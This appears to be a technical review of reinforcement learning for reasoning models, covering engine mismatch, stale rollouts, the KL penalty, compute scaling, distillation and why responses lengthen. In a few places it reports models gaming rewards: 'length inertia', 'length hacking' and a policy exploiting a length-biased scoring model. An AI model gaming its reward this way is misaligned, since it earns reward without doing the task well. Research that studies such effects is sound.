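*Diagnosing* introduces VeXact, an inference engine whose probabilities match the training engine's exactly, to test whether the mismatch alone can ruin a run. It compares two training runs of a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model that differ only in their inference engine, one using VeXact and the other vLLM. The vLLM run began to deteriorate after update 280. Its training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255, and its validation reward on AIME 2024 fell from 0.293 to 0.067. The VeXact run kept improving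 and reached a training reward of 0.753 and a validation reward of 0.534. This is strong evidence that numerical mismatch can cause a collapse by itself.

*Beyond Precision* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) derives an upper bound on the gradient error that grows with the square of response length, so tripling the length makes the bound nine times as large. Each token adds some error of its own, and later tokens are also affected by earlier discrepancies. The actual error may grow more slowly than the bound, but the result helps explain why a run can seem stable until its responses lengthen.

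### Correcting the mismatch

Tang and colleagues tested three ways of handling the mismatch on their 104-billion-parameter model:

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Both probabilities in the ratio come from the inference engine | Collapse within about 800 updates |
| The same ratio with IcePop, which drops tokens when the engines disagree too much | Collapse near update 2,700 |
| The current probability comes from the training engine and the old one from the inference engine | Stable |

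When the uncorrected run collapsed, the gap between the engines shot up, entropy fell to zero and the reward crashed. The ratio in the stable run was

$$\rho_{i,t} = \frac{\pi_{\text{train},\,\theta}(o_{i,t})}{\pi_{\text{inference},\,\text{old}}(o_{i,t})}$$

It compares the policy being updated with the one that generated the token, so it accounts for both the engine gap and any updates since sampling. Tang and colleagues also point out that it needs no extra calculation and no threshold for dropping tokens.

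This ratio isn't always enough. In the VeXact study, the training reward of a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained by GRPO with the same ratio fell to about 0.4, compared with 0.93 under VeXact. When the training engine was used for both probabilities, the reward eventually dropped to nearly zero. The researchers argue that the correct ratio can't fully solve the problem because the gradient still improves the training engine's version of the policy, while the inference engine generates the next rollouts. In a small test, 17.3% of token probabilities moved in the wrong direction after an update when using vLLM, compared with none when using VeXact.

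Tang and colleagues used CISPO, a KL penalty and higher numerical precision alongside the ratio, and any of these could account for their better result. The VeXact researchers got close to their own reference run by both capping the correction for each token and discarding whole responses in which the total mismatch was too large.

The formula from Yu and colleagues implies that a fixed cap mostly affects rare tokens. They propose a cap of $1 + \lambda(1-p)$, where $p$ is the token's probability, so the cap is tighter for tokens the model is confident about. With $\lambda = 2$, the cap is 2.98 for a token with a probability of 1% and 1.02 for one with a probability of 99%. This method had the highest average score on five mathematics tests for each of the three mixture-of-experts models they trained.

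Developers can also reduce the gap at its source. Tang and colleagues kept most of the network in BF16 but used 32-bit numbers for the attention softmax, which decides how much weight each earlier token receives, and for the output layer, which produces the logits. Both feed into exponentials, which magnify small errors. The change removed sudden spikes in the loss. *FP8-RL* (2026) lists other options, such as replaying the inference engine's choice of experts during training and switching both engines to FP16, a 16-bit format with finer rounding than BF16.

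*Beyond Precision* reports weaker results for such fixes. Its 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model collapsed at around update 300. Capping the ratio for each token was the only ratio correction that prevented the collapse, and most of the others just delayed it. Cutting the learning rate from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷ also kept the mismatch small, so the mismatch is probably not just constant background noise. The researchers suspect that large updates push the weights into regions where rounding errors have bigger effects, but they haven't confirmed this.

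A low learning rate from the start would waste time, so the schedule lowers it only after a warning sign, a jump in response length. In these runs, the average response jumped from about 1,000 tokens to between 3,000 and 4,000 at around update 100. The schedule begins halving the learning rate some time after the jump, down to a tenth of its original value. This stabilized both the 4-billion- and 8-billion-parameter models and raised their best validation scores.

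Khatri and colleagues recommend tracking the share of rollouts cut off at the length limit. At a batch size of 768, runs usually became unstable when this share reached 10–15%. In their final recipe, it stayed below 5% for more than 90% of training.

### Stale rollouts

Generating rollouts takes most of the time in a long run. *SortedRL* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that it can take 70% of training time when responses may reach 16,000 tokens. For a 32-billion-parameter model, one round typically takes 15 to 20 minutes, and much of the hardware sits idle meanwhile because a few responses are far longer than the rest. In one sample of 512, 80% finished within 3,000 tokens, while about 5% continued to the limit.

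*SortedRL* reduces idle time by updating the model on short responses as soon as enough of them are ready. The updated model then works on the longer ones. The software loads no new problems until it finishes the current group, so that hard problems needing long answers aren't neglected. The share of idle time fell from 74% to less than 6%.

Asynchronous training lets the training and inference engines work at the same time. Khatri and colleagues used PipelineRL, which sends new weights to the inference engine after every update. This can happen in the middle of a response, so the start and end of one response can come from different versions of the policy. The researchers let training run up to eight updates ahead of generation. For the same compute, the model learned much faster with PipelineRL than with the usual method of making eight updates on each finished batch.

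The VeXact study cites a 2026 experiment by Marek and Ryabinin in which clipping helped with stale rollouts but failed against numerical mismatch between engines, which exists even before the first update. An asynchronous run has both problems and may need a separate remedy for each.

### The dispute over the KL penalty

In training on human preferences, the KL penalty keeps the policy from exploiting errors in the reward model (*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). This reason for using the penalty is weaker when a program checks the answers. DAPO omits it, as do Khatri and colleagues. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) also omits it, arguing that the penalty's effect on reasoning is often negligible or even harmful.

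*CARE-RFT* (2026) found that models improved more on MATH without the penalty, but that the penalty preserved their factual accuracy and calibration (how well their confidence matches their accuracy). The paper argues that the penalty discourages new ways of reasoning because it can grow without limit when the reference model assigns a token almost zero probability.

That objection depends on how developers apply the penalty. If they subtract $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ from the reward, the penalty does keep growing as $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ approaches zero. GRPO's version pulls a token back with a strength of $\beta(1 - \pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_\theta)$, which never exceeds $\beta$. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) reports that the choice of formula, the coefficient and whether the penalty goes in the reward or the loss can all affect stability and performance on unfamiliar tasks. Teams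 that disagree about the KL penalty may therefore have tested different versions of it.

Tang and colleagues have some of the clearest evidence for the penalty. When they removed it from first-stage training of the 104-billion-parameter model, the gap between the engines kept growing, entropy collapsed and the reward crashed. A penalty with a coefficient of only 0.0001 kept the run stable. This may be because the pushes from right and wrong rollouts partly cancel out, while the penalty always pulls towards the reference, so even a weak pull could add up over thousands of updates.

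Yet they dropped the penalty in the second stage, arguing that it would restrict exploration for no benefit. By then, the conditions had changed in several ways:

| | First stage | Second stage |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Base model that rarely reasons step by step | Base model fine-tuned on shortened solutions |
| Gap between engines | Grows as responses lengthen | Small at the start |
| Loss | Token-level, which favors longer responses | Sample-level, which doesn't |
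| KL penalty | Yes | No |

The first stage had to change the model drastically while its responses were growing, so more could go wrong. But the ablation used only the base model and doesn't show which of these differences mattered or whether a penalty would have hurt the second stage.

Other runs suggest that starting from a base model isn't the whole explanation. The DAPO team trained a base model without a KL penalty, but it was not a mixture-of-experts model, and DAPO's clipping removes the gradient from many rare tokens. Khatri and colleagues ran 7,400 updates without a penalty, starting from a fine-tuned model and using 32-bit precision in the output layer. The penalty may be most useful when a mixture-of-experts base model is combined with a strong push on rare tokens and fast-growing responses. Some researchers also want to keep the penalty because anchoring training to the base model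 could help preserve the variety of a model's solutions. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes growing evidence that training on right-or-wrong rewards reduces this variety.

Even a run that doesn't penalize drift from the original model may need to limit how far each update moves the policy from the one that generated the rollouts. Yao and colleagues removed this limit in six setups, and performance dropped during training in three of them. In one, Qwen3-4B's accuracy fell from 25% to 17%. A standard KL penalty on drift from the rollout policy performed worse than their own method, DRPO. They conclude that the limit is necessary and that its form matters a great deal.

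### Predicting the return on compute

Reinforcement learning used to take a small share of the compute for training a model. R1-Zero's run took about 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75% of its pretraining compute, according to Khatri and colleagues. They also say that OpenAI increased its reinforcement learning compute more than tenfold from o1 to o3. At R1-Zero's proportions, a tenfold increase would bring it to more than a third of pretraining compute, so it would be useful to know in advance how much the extra compute will improve the model.

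Khatri and colleagues spent over 400,000 GPU-hours on this question. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on reasoning examples and then trained it on about 53,000 mathematics problems, keeping 1,000 aside for validation. Every 100 updates, they measured its average pass rate on the validation problems and fitted this curve:

$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

$R_0$ is the starting pass rate, and $R_C$ is the pass rate after $C$ GPU-hours. $A$ is the ceiling the curve approaches. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute needed for half of the total gain, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve rises.

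For their recommended recipe, ScaleRL, $A$ was 0.61, $B$ was 1.92 and $C_{\text{mid}}$ was 2,542 GPU-hours. The model therefore makes half of its possible gain in the first 2,542 GPU-hours. Doubling the compute raises this to 79%. A second doubling raises it to 93% and a third to 98%.

The curve, fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their largest run, also closely predicted the results up to 100,000. An ordinary power law fitted to the same data predicted an eventual pass rate of 100%, even though the run was leveling off at around 65%. Three repeats of a smaller run showed that differences in $A$ of less than about 0.02 could be due to chance.

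| ScaleRL run | Ceiling $A$ | $C_{\text{mid}}$, GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, 8-billion-parameter model | 0.610 | 2,542 |
| Longer rollouts, up to about 32,000 tokens | 0.645 | 11,272 |
| Larger batches (2,048) | 0.645 | 10,909 |
| Larger model, Llama 4 Scout | 0.710 | 4,242 |

Longer rollouts and larger batches raised the level at which performance plateaued, but needed over four times as much compute to get halfway to that level. A team that compared these settings in short runs would probably reject both. Changing the number of rollouts per problem while keeping the total batch size the same made little difference.

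### What raises the ceiling

Khatri and colleagues first changed one part of a basic recipe at a time. Computing the output layer in 32-bit precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, which suggests that numerical mismatch can lower it considerably. The CISPO and GSPO losses both had a much higher ceiling than DAPO's, although GSPO sometimes diverged midway through training. Dividing advantages by the standard deviation hardly changed the results.

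They then combined the best choices into ScaleRL and undid them one at a time, using 16,000 GPU-hours for each run. This time, every version reached about the same ceiling, and the versions differed mostly in speed. Going back to DAPO's loss lowered $B$ from 2.01 to 1.77 but left the ceiling almost unchanged. When the rest of the recipe is sound, no single choice seems essential for the 8-billion-parameter model, though the 32-bit output layer still helped the larger Scout model.

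The paper is inconsistent about whether the method of asynchronous training affects the performance ceiling. The abstract lists it among the choices that mainly affect speed, while an appendix calls it one of the few that shift the ceiling. In the direct comparison, PipelineRL was much faster and its ceiling was only slightly higher, which fits the abstract better.

The formula assumes a fixed model and a fixed set of problems, so new problems may raise the ceiling. *RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had stopped improving after more than 20,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning. Continuing with the original problems raised its average on six tests by 0.49 points. Switching to problems generated by 400 programs, which make them harder as the model improves, raised the average by 3.37 points with less than a third of the compute.

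Repeating problems is less harmful than this might suggest, at least earlier in training. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, kept the total amount of training constant and varied how often each problem appeared. Up to 25 repetitions did not significantly reduce performance, while 100 led to overfitting.

### Larger models and distillation

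Tan and colleagues also measured the effect of model size by training Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters on mathematics. They found that the error rate $L$ follows

$$\log L = -k(N)\log C + E(N) \qquad k(N) = \frac{K_{\max}}{1 + N_0/N}$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $C$ is compute and $E(N)$ sets the starting level. The slope $k(N)$ shows how quickly the error falls as compute increases. Larger models have steeper slopes, but the improvement flattens beyond 32 billion parameters. With little compute, the 32-billion-parameter model even beat the 72-billion-parameter one, since it could make more updates for the same cost. The same formula fitted Llama models well.

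Unlike Khatri and colleagues' curve, this one has no ceiling, so the predicted error eventually approaches zero. It probably describes the steep middle part of training, before the gains level off. The improvement was mostly limited to mathematics.

Tang and colleagues compared much larger models. Their trillion-parameter model scored 89.1% on AIME 2024 after 3,600 updates, while their 104-billion-parameter model scored 71.7% after 5,200. But the larger model uses 63 billion parameters for each token, compared with 7.4 billion for the smaller one. If the rollouts were equally numerous and long, the larger model's 3,600 updates took about six times as much compute as the smaller model's 5,200. The comparison shows that the larger model learns more from each update, but not that it learns more per GPU-hour.

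For the smaller model, copying the larger one worked better than reinforcement learning. Tang and colleagues fine-tuned the 104-billion-parameter base model on solutions from the trillion-parameter model, a process called distillation:

| Training of the 104-billion-parameter model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AIME 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-stage reinforcement learning | 71.2% | 63.5% | 65.3% |
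| Distillation from the larger model | 86.2% | 77.2% | 78.0% |

DeepSeek had seen a similar gap with Qwen2.5-32B, which scored 47% on AIME 2024 after reinforcement learning and 72.6% after distillation from R1. Tang and colleagues raised the distilled score to 78.4% with solutions from their own model, using 100,000 examples instead of DeepSeek's 800,000.

Distillation takes little compute only if the teacher has already been trained. The 104-billion-parameter model also stayed below its teacher, which scored 84.2% on AIME 2026 after its first stage. Developers with access to a stronger model will usually do better to distill from it first, but a developer building the strongest model has no such teacher and must rely on reinforcement learning for new gains.

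## Why the chain of thought grows longer

R1-Zero's responses grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands over training, although no part of the reward depended directly on length. The growth was steady except at update 8,200, when DeepSeek raised the maximum response length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens and both length and accuracy jumped.

*DeepSeek-R1* attributes the growth to the model learning to solve problems by thinking for longer. That is probably one cause, but responses can also grow because of how the loss sums over tokens, how much room the context window leaves, or how loosely the format rules define a finished answer.

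### Longer attempts can earn more rewards

Checking a step or trying a second method sometimes turns a wrong answer into a right one. Rollouts that contain such steps tend to score above their group's average, so the update makes those steps more likely. The steps add tokens, so responses get longer as a side effect.

In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025), Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues isolated this mechanism in a small task. The model had to multiply 50 numbers, each either 1 or −1. In 75% of the pretraining examples, the response was just the product. The other 25% listed the running product after each number, which makes each step easy. It is extremely hard to train a network to compute the whole product in one step, so the pretrained model's short responses were guesses, and half were right. Its long responses were almost always right,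 but only 25% of its responses were long, the same share as in the pretraining data.

Suppose the model is now trained to imitate only its correct responses, as in STaR. Out of 1,000 responses, 250 are long and correct, and 375 are short and correct by luck, so long responses make up 40% of the training examples. Their share rises to 57%, 73% and then 84% over further rounds. In the experiments, reinforcement learning raised accuracy from chance to 100% almost immediately, measured by taking the most probable token at each step, and response length grew from 1 token to 50. Tsilivis and colleagues saw the same pattern in Llama models first fine-tuned on a mixture of short and long solutions to GSM8K and MATH problems.

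However, when GRPO started from a checkpoint with too little pretraining, responses could get longer without the model learning the task.

The mechanism requires the model to write some long, correct solutions before reinforcement learning begins. R1-Zero's base model plausibly did this. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, gave it 500 MATH questions and found that a fair number of the responses already contained phrases such as "wait" or a decision to check the work.

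GRPO compares rollouts for the same problem, so it encourages longer responses when the longer attempts at that problem succeed more often than the shorter ones. A model can therefore benefit from writing more on each problem even though, in published averages, wrong answers are usually much longer than right ones. In *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues, 2025), a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from R1 averaged 6,953 tokens for right answers on AIME 2024 and 14,576 for wrong ones. These averages mix different problems, and hard problems lead to both long responses and wrong answers.

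### The habit spreads to easy problems

When every rollout for a problem is correct, all the advantages are zero, so training on that problem doesn't favor longer responses. Responses to such problems still get longer. In *Anti-Length Shift*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) selected problems that a model already solved in every rollout when training began. The average length of its responses to them rose during reinforcement learning, and also when the same starting model was given supervised training instead. The increase appeared on test problems as well as training problems, so overfitting doesn't explain it.

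They also counted "reasoning words" such as "however" and "wait", which became more common as responses lengthened. The increase was larger on problems the model solved less than 60% of the time, but it also occurred on those it always solved. Wu and colleagues conclude that training on hard problems makes the model write these words more often, and that the effect carries over to easy problems because the same weights handle both. Once the model has written "wait", it tends to go on with another check, whether or not one is needed. The word counts show only a correlation, but rewards on the easy problems are unlikely to have caused the growth, because the advantages on those problems were zero.

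Tang and colleagues describe a similar effect, which they call "length inertia", in training the Ring models. Responses kept getting longer on simple questions that the model answered correctly at the first attempt. They attribute this to the token-level loss, which weights every token equally, and say the model learned that writing more was a safe way to collect reward. The token-level loss can't be the whole cause, because Wu and colleagues also found responses growing longer with ordinary GRPO, which divides each rollout's contribution by its length.

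Wu and colleagues' measurement is also cleaner because they fixed their set of problems at the start. If Tang and colleagues reselected the simple questions in each batch, later batches would have included problems that the model had only just learned to solve, which may need longer answers.

### What the loss does to length

GRPO's usual loss is sample-level. It divides each rollout's summed token losses by the rollout's length, so every rollout has the same total weight. A token-level loss omits this division or uses the same divisor for every rollout, so longer rollouts have more total weight.

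In the earlier group with 4 correct rollouts out of 16, each wrong rollout had an advantage of −0.58. Suppose one wrong rollout has 1,000 tokens and another has 8,000, and the token-level loss divides each token's term by 8,000.

| Length of wrong rollout | Sample-level, per token | Sample-level, total | Token-level, per token | Token-level, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | −0.00058 | −0.58 | −0.00007 | −0.07 |
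| 8,000 tokens | −0.00007 | −0.58 | −0.00007 | −0.58 |

With the sample-level loss, each token in the long answer receives an eighth of the penalty given to a token in the short one. Liu and colleagues argue that this encourages the model to make its wrong answers longer. Among right answers, the same loss favors short ones. Liu and colleagues also suggest that R1-Zero's answers may have grown longer partly because of this bias rather than better reasoning.

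Their algorithm, Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO Done Right"), makes two corrections:

- It divides by a constant, such as the maximum response length, instead of each rollout's own length. This turns the loss into a token-level one.
- It no longer divides the advantage by the group's standard deviation, so lopsided groups lose their extra weight.

Together, these changes restore the plain policy gradient with the group's average reward as the baseline. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that removing the biases makes the gradient noisier.

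Liu and colleagues trained the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model on MATH problems, once with GRPO and once with Dr. GRPO. In both runs, responses first grew longer as the reward rose. When the reward began to level off, GRPO's responses kept growing, while Dr. GRPO's largely stopped. On five mathematics tests, Dr. GRPO's wrong answers were much shorter than GRPO's, with no overall loss of accuracy. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model showed a similar difference. Dr. GRPO makes both corrections at once, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of dividing by length.

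The same bias may affect PPO runs. The PPO formula doesn't divide by length, but Liu and colleagues checked five open-source implementations and found that all five did. They suspect that programmers carried the practice over from pretraining, where text comes in fixed-length blocks and the division is harmless.

Tang and colleagues report what looks like the opposite result. On their 104-billion-parameter base model, the token-level loss, which removes the division by length, made responses grow substantially, while the sample-level loss kept their length flat. In the other study, removing that division restrained growth.

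Tang and colleagues reason that longer responses produce larger gradients under a token-level loss. This applies to wrong responses too. In the table, the 8,000-token wrong answer receives eight times the total penalty of the 1,000-token one, so larger gradients alone don't determine whether responses get longer or shorter.

A simplified model helps here. Suppose the policy has the same small chance of stopping after every token, and its responses average $L$ tokens. Differentiating the log probability of a rollout with $T_i$ tokens and advantage $A_i$ gives its push towards continuing:

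$$w_i\,A_i\left(\frac{T_i}{L} - 1\right)$$

The weight per token, $w_i$, is $1/T_i$ for the sample-level loss and a constant for the token-level loss. GRPO's advantages add up to zero within a group, so adding up these pushes leaves a simple condition for responses to lengthen:

$$\text{token-level: } \text{mean}(T)_{\text{right}} > \text{mean}(T)_{\text{wrong}}$$

$$\text{sample-level: } \text{mean}(1/T)_{\text{right}} < \text{mean}(1/T)_{\text{wrong}}$$

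Under the token-level loss, responses grow if the right ones are longer on average. The sample-level loss compares averages of $1/T$, which depend mostly on the short rollouts. The two losses can therefore disagree about the same group:

| Lengths of right rollouts | Lengths of wrong rollouts | Token-level loss | Sample-level loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 and 3,000 | 1,000 and 8,000 | Shorter responses | Longer responses |
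| 500 and 8,000 | 940 and 940 | Longer responses | Almost no change |

The first row resembles the case that worries Liu and colleagues, in which some wrong answers run long. The second could describe a base model that usually writes short answers but occasionally succeeds with a long one, which is closer to Tang and colleagues' first stage. Both findings can be correct if the lengths of right and wrong rollouts differed between the two studies.

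This reconciliation is possible but unproven. When a real model stops depends on what it has written, and the two studies also differed in model size, clipping and the KL penalty. Settling the question would require the lengths of right and wrong rollouts for the same problems in both runs.

Evidence from another task also supports the idea that the direction depends on which rollouts are long. *Falcon Perception-HD* (2026) describes a model that lists the objects in crowded images. A good rollout that finds about 500 objects can exceed 30,000 tokens, while one that stops early may be a tenth as long. The sample-level loss divides each rollout's loss by its length, so each token in the short rollout gets about ten times the weight. Early in training, short rollouts were also more likely to have positive advantages, so this loss pushed the model towards listing fewer objects.

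*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, recommends Dr. GRPO when responses keep getting longer but accuracy doesn't improve. That advice suits a model whose wrong answers ramble. But Tang and colleagues' results suggest that Dr. GRPO's change to the loss could make responses longer on a base model that still writes too little.

### Wrong answers and the decision to stop

Fatemi and colleagues focus on the token that ends a response. The update makes every token of a wrong rollout less probable, including the end token, so the model is more likely to continue the next time it reaches a similar point. A correct rollout has the reverse effect. They therefore expect responses to lengthen while the model is failing and to shorten once it succeeds.

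They also object to the argument about dividing by length. A longer response has a larger divisor but also more terms to add up, so the divisor alone doesn't determine the effect.

The argument about stopping is also incomplete, because it leaves out the earlier tokens in a wrong rollout. At each of those tokens the model chose to continue, and the update makes those choices less probable too. In the simplified model, the two effects cancel exactly for a rollout of average length. A wrong rollout pushes the model to write more only if it was shorter than average, and to write less if it was longer. Having more wrong rollouts than correct ones doesn't change this in GRPO, because their total advantages cancel. In the group with 4 correct rollouts, the 12 wrong ones have a combined advantage of −6.9 and the 4 correct ones have +6.9.

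Training on only right or only wrong rollouts can change how long a model's responses become. In *RL in Name Only?* (2025), a model trained on both right and wrong rollouts wrote longer responses than one trained on right rollouts alone. In *Dissecting Long Reasoning Models*, Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained one copy of a 7-billion-parameter distilled model on only right rollouts and another on only wrong ones. When they limited test responses to 8,192 tokens, the AIME 2024 score fell by 1.3 points for the copy trained on right rollouts and by 3.9 points for the other. This suggests that the copy trained on wrong rollouts relied more on long responses.

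PPO needs a separate analysis because its advantages don't have to cancel within a group. Fatemi and colleagues show that if $\lambda$ is below 1 and the value network's predictions change little from token to token, the average loss for a response of $T$ tokens is roughly proportional to

$$-\frac{R}{T(1-\lambda)}$$

where $R$ is the final reward minus the value network's last prediction. If $R$ is −0.5 and $\lambda$ is 0.95, this is 0.01 for a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens but only 0.00125 for one of 8,000. With a positive $R$, short responses have the lower loss.

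One test used PPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model on four olympiad problems that it never solved, so every response received a reward of −0.5. Responses still got longer, and the loss fell as they grew. The growth is informative because there were no successes to reinforce. The falling loss is weaker evidence, since the loss formula divides by the response length $T$ and would give a lower loss for longer responses whatever made them longer.

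*DeepSeek-R1* points out that PPO's per-token KL penalty can discourage longer responses. For example, with a coefficient of 0.001 and an average divergence of 0.05 per token, the penalty is 0.05 for a response of 1,000 tokens and 0.5 for one of 10,000, which is half the reward for a correct answer. Whether responses lengthen under PPO therefore depends on $\lambda$, the KL penalty and how often the model succeeds.

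### Room to write

A rollout that reaches the end of the response window before giving an answer normally receives no accuracy reward. The window therefore implicitly penalizes length, and enlarging it reduces that penalty.

This probably accounts for much of R1-Zero's jump at update 8,200. Some of the jump may have come before any further training. If 10% of rollouts had been hitting the old limit and now ran to twice that length, the average length would have risen by about 3,300 tokens. Some of these rollouts would also have reached a correct answer, which would help explain why accuracy rose at the same time.

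Developers often enlarge the window in steps to avoid spending compute on long rollouts that are mostly useless. DeepScaleR, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, was trained with windows of 8,192, then 16,384, then 24,576 tokens. According to Mu and colleagues, its developers had noticed that most overlong responses were wrong or repeated themselves endlessly. Tang and colleagues started with a window of 4,000 tokens and doubled it every 800 updates until it reached 64,000.

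A larger window can also make responses longer than the problems require. When Tang and colleagues compared windows of 16,000 and 32,000 tokens on their smaller model, the larger window made the average response nearly twice as long but improved the reward only marginally. Responses grew longer on all problems, not just the difficult ones that might have needed the room.

The format reward matters too, because it defines what counts as a finished response. Tang and colleagues tested two versions:

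| | Looser format | Stricter format |
|---|---|---|
| Required tags | Around the reasoning only | Around the reasoning and around the answer |
| Ending | No rule | The response must stop right after the closing answer tag |
| Result | Length rose quickly while the reward stayed flat | Responses ended properly |

With the looser format, the model gave its answer and then produced garbled text without stopping. The format reward did not penalize this text because it had no rule about what came after the reasoning. A chart of average length would have shown the same kind of rise as R1-Zero's, although none of the additional tokens were reasoning. The team used the stricter format in every stage.

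More detailed rewards can themselves encourage longer responses. *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) rewards a model for meeting a list of criteria about its reasoning. A longer response can meet more criteria, so the training also includes a penalty proportional to length.

*Cliff* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses a similar problem. Its method uses a stronger model to find the first mistake in each wrong rollout, then treats the tokens before the mistake more favorably than those after it. If the earlier tokens earned positive credit, the policy could collect more of it by writing more before the mistake. To avoid this "length hacking", the method sets their credit to zero before a final adjustment that centers the advantages. It also treats any rollout that exceeds the length limit as wrong from its first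 token.

### When responses get shorter

In several reinforcement learning runs, responses became much shorter. The table shows four of these runs, all of which started from Qwen models distilled from R1. The first two rows come from Wu and colleagues and the last two from Fatemi and colleagues. The two groups used different test settings, so each row is best read on its own.

| Starting model | Training | Average tokens on AIME 2024 | AIME 2024 score |
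|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | DeepScaleR | 15,498 → 9,430 | 30.0% → 40.3% |
| 7 billion parameters | DAPO-DeepScaleR | 13,088 → 9,983 | 55.1% → 57.6% |
| 1.5 billion parameters | PPO on eight MATH problems | 12,104 → 6,752 | 32.5% → 30.0% |
| 7 billion parameters | PPO on eight MATH problems | 10,510 → 6,632 | 53.3% → 51.7% |

All four models had already learned to write very long responses by imitating R1, so they had plenty to cut, unlike a base model that answers in a few hundred tokens.

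The windows and rewards also favored shorter responses. DeepScaleR's first window was only about half as long as the starting model's average AIME response, so the model had to finish sooner to get any reward. In the PPO runs, a wrong answer in the required box scored −0.5, while a response with no boxed answer, such as one that ran out of room, scored −1.

The difficulty of the training problems may also matter. In another experiment, Fatemi and colleagues trained on three sets of four AIME problems, which the starting model solved 37.5%, 25% and 16% of the time. In every set, responses got shorter as accuracy improved. The same happened with GRPO, which had no extra penalty for a missing answer. They conclude that training on problems a model can sometimes solve makes its responses shorter, while training on unsolvable ones makes them longer.

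That rule does not hold for every model. R1-Zero solved an increasing share of its problems, and its responses grew throughout training. The difference probably depends on how much the model reasons before reinforcement learning. If it already reasons at length, its longest attempts at a problem often go in circles, so shorter ones succeed more often, whereas a model that barely reasons is more likely to succeed with longer attempts. Responses are therefore most likely to shorten when a distilled or heavily trained model works on problems it can solve, especially with a short context window.

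Length can also fall for reasons unrelated to better reasoning. When Fatemi and colleagues trained a model with GRPO on four problems it never solved, every advantage was zero, so only the KL penalty affected the weights. Responses soon fell below 80 tokens, probably because shorter responses received a smaller penalty.

A learned reward can make responses longer or shorter. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) describes a scoring model that gave lower scores to longer responses, even among correct ones. Training with the uncorrected score shortened responses by 35.2%. As the researchers removed more of the score's dependence on length, the change in response length went from −4.2% to +12.8% to +33.6%. They attribute both the shortening and the lengthening to the policy exploiting the reward, since neither made the answers more correct.

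## Whether longer reasoning is better, and how length is controlled

The claim that longer reasoning is better can mean three things: that accuracy and response length rise together over training, that the longer attempts at a given problem are right more often, or that a trained model does better when made to write more than it otherwise would. Evidence for one of these claims doesn't establish the others.

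### Accuracy and length over training

Accuracy and length rose together when Microsoft applied reinforcement learning to Phi-4-reasoning. During the run, the AIME score correlated strongly with response length but only weakly with the reward. The resulting model, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, produces responses about 1.5 times as long as those of Phi-4-reasoning. Its average score over 50 runs of AIME 2025 is 78.0%, up from 63.1%.

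However, wrong answers grew longer at a faster rate than right ones. Microsoft's researchers attribute this to their reward, which gave a very short wrong answer −1.0 and a longer one −0.5. But the penalty stopped shrinking at 3,702 tokens, so it can't explain growth beyond that length. The sample-level loss may explain some of the later growth, because it spreads the penalty for a wrong answer over all its tokens, so each token in a long answer is penalized less.

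The extra tokens did not raise accuracy on calendar planning, mazes or logic problems, and the LiveCodeBench score fell from 53.8% to 53.1%. During the supervised training before this run, accuracy rose even though the average response got slightly shorter.

Separating the effect of length from everything else that training changes takes more than one run. In *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026) trained many copies of three small models with the same setup but different kinds and strengths of length control. In most cases, accuracy rose with average length up to a point, then leveled off or fell. The best copy of Qwen3-4B-Base trained with a length penalty scored 24.7% on AIME 2024 with about 6,600 tokens per response, while the copy trained without one scored 19.5% with more than 12,000.

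AIME 2025, the hardest of the four mathematics tests, was an exception. The two Qwen3 models kept improving on it up to the longest responses, one from 27.4% to 35.6% and the other from 13.3% to 21.5%. The best length evidently depends on how hard the problems are for the model. The researchers doubled the length limit at test time to check whether the declines elsewhere came from responses being cut off, but the pattern did not change.

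One study found that as reasoning got longer, the most common answer across repeated attempts was right on a growing share of problems, even where the accuracy of single attempts had stalled or fallen. For example, suppose a policy that reasons briefly gives the right answer in 30 of 64 attempts at a problem and the same wrong answer in the other 34. Its accuracy is 47%, but its most common answer is wrong. A policy that reasons at length might give the right answer 26 times and spread the other 38 attempts over many different wrong answers. Its accuracy is 41%, but its most common answer is right. Longer reasoning is therefore more useful to someone who takes a majority vote than to someone who reads one response.

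### Longer attempts at the same problem

In most published averages, right answers are shorter than wrong ones, but those averages mix easy and hard problems. Suppose a model always writes 2,000 tokens on an easy problem and 10,000 on a hard one, and solves the easy one in 90% of attempts and the hard one in 10%. Its right answers average 2,800 tokens and its wrong ones 9,200, although length makes no difference within either problem. A fair test of whether length matters has to compare attempts at the same problem.

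Wang, Xu and colleagues (*Re²*, 2026) compared the length and correctness of 128 attempts per problem. They tested the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on the 2023 AMC, an easier competition than AIME, and the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepScaleR model on AIME 2025. Longer attempts were less often right, both across each test and among attempts at the same problem.

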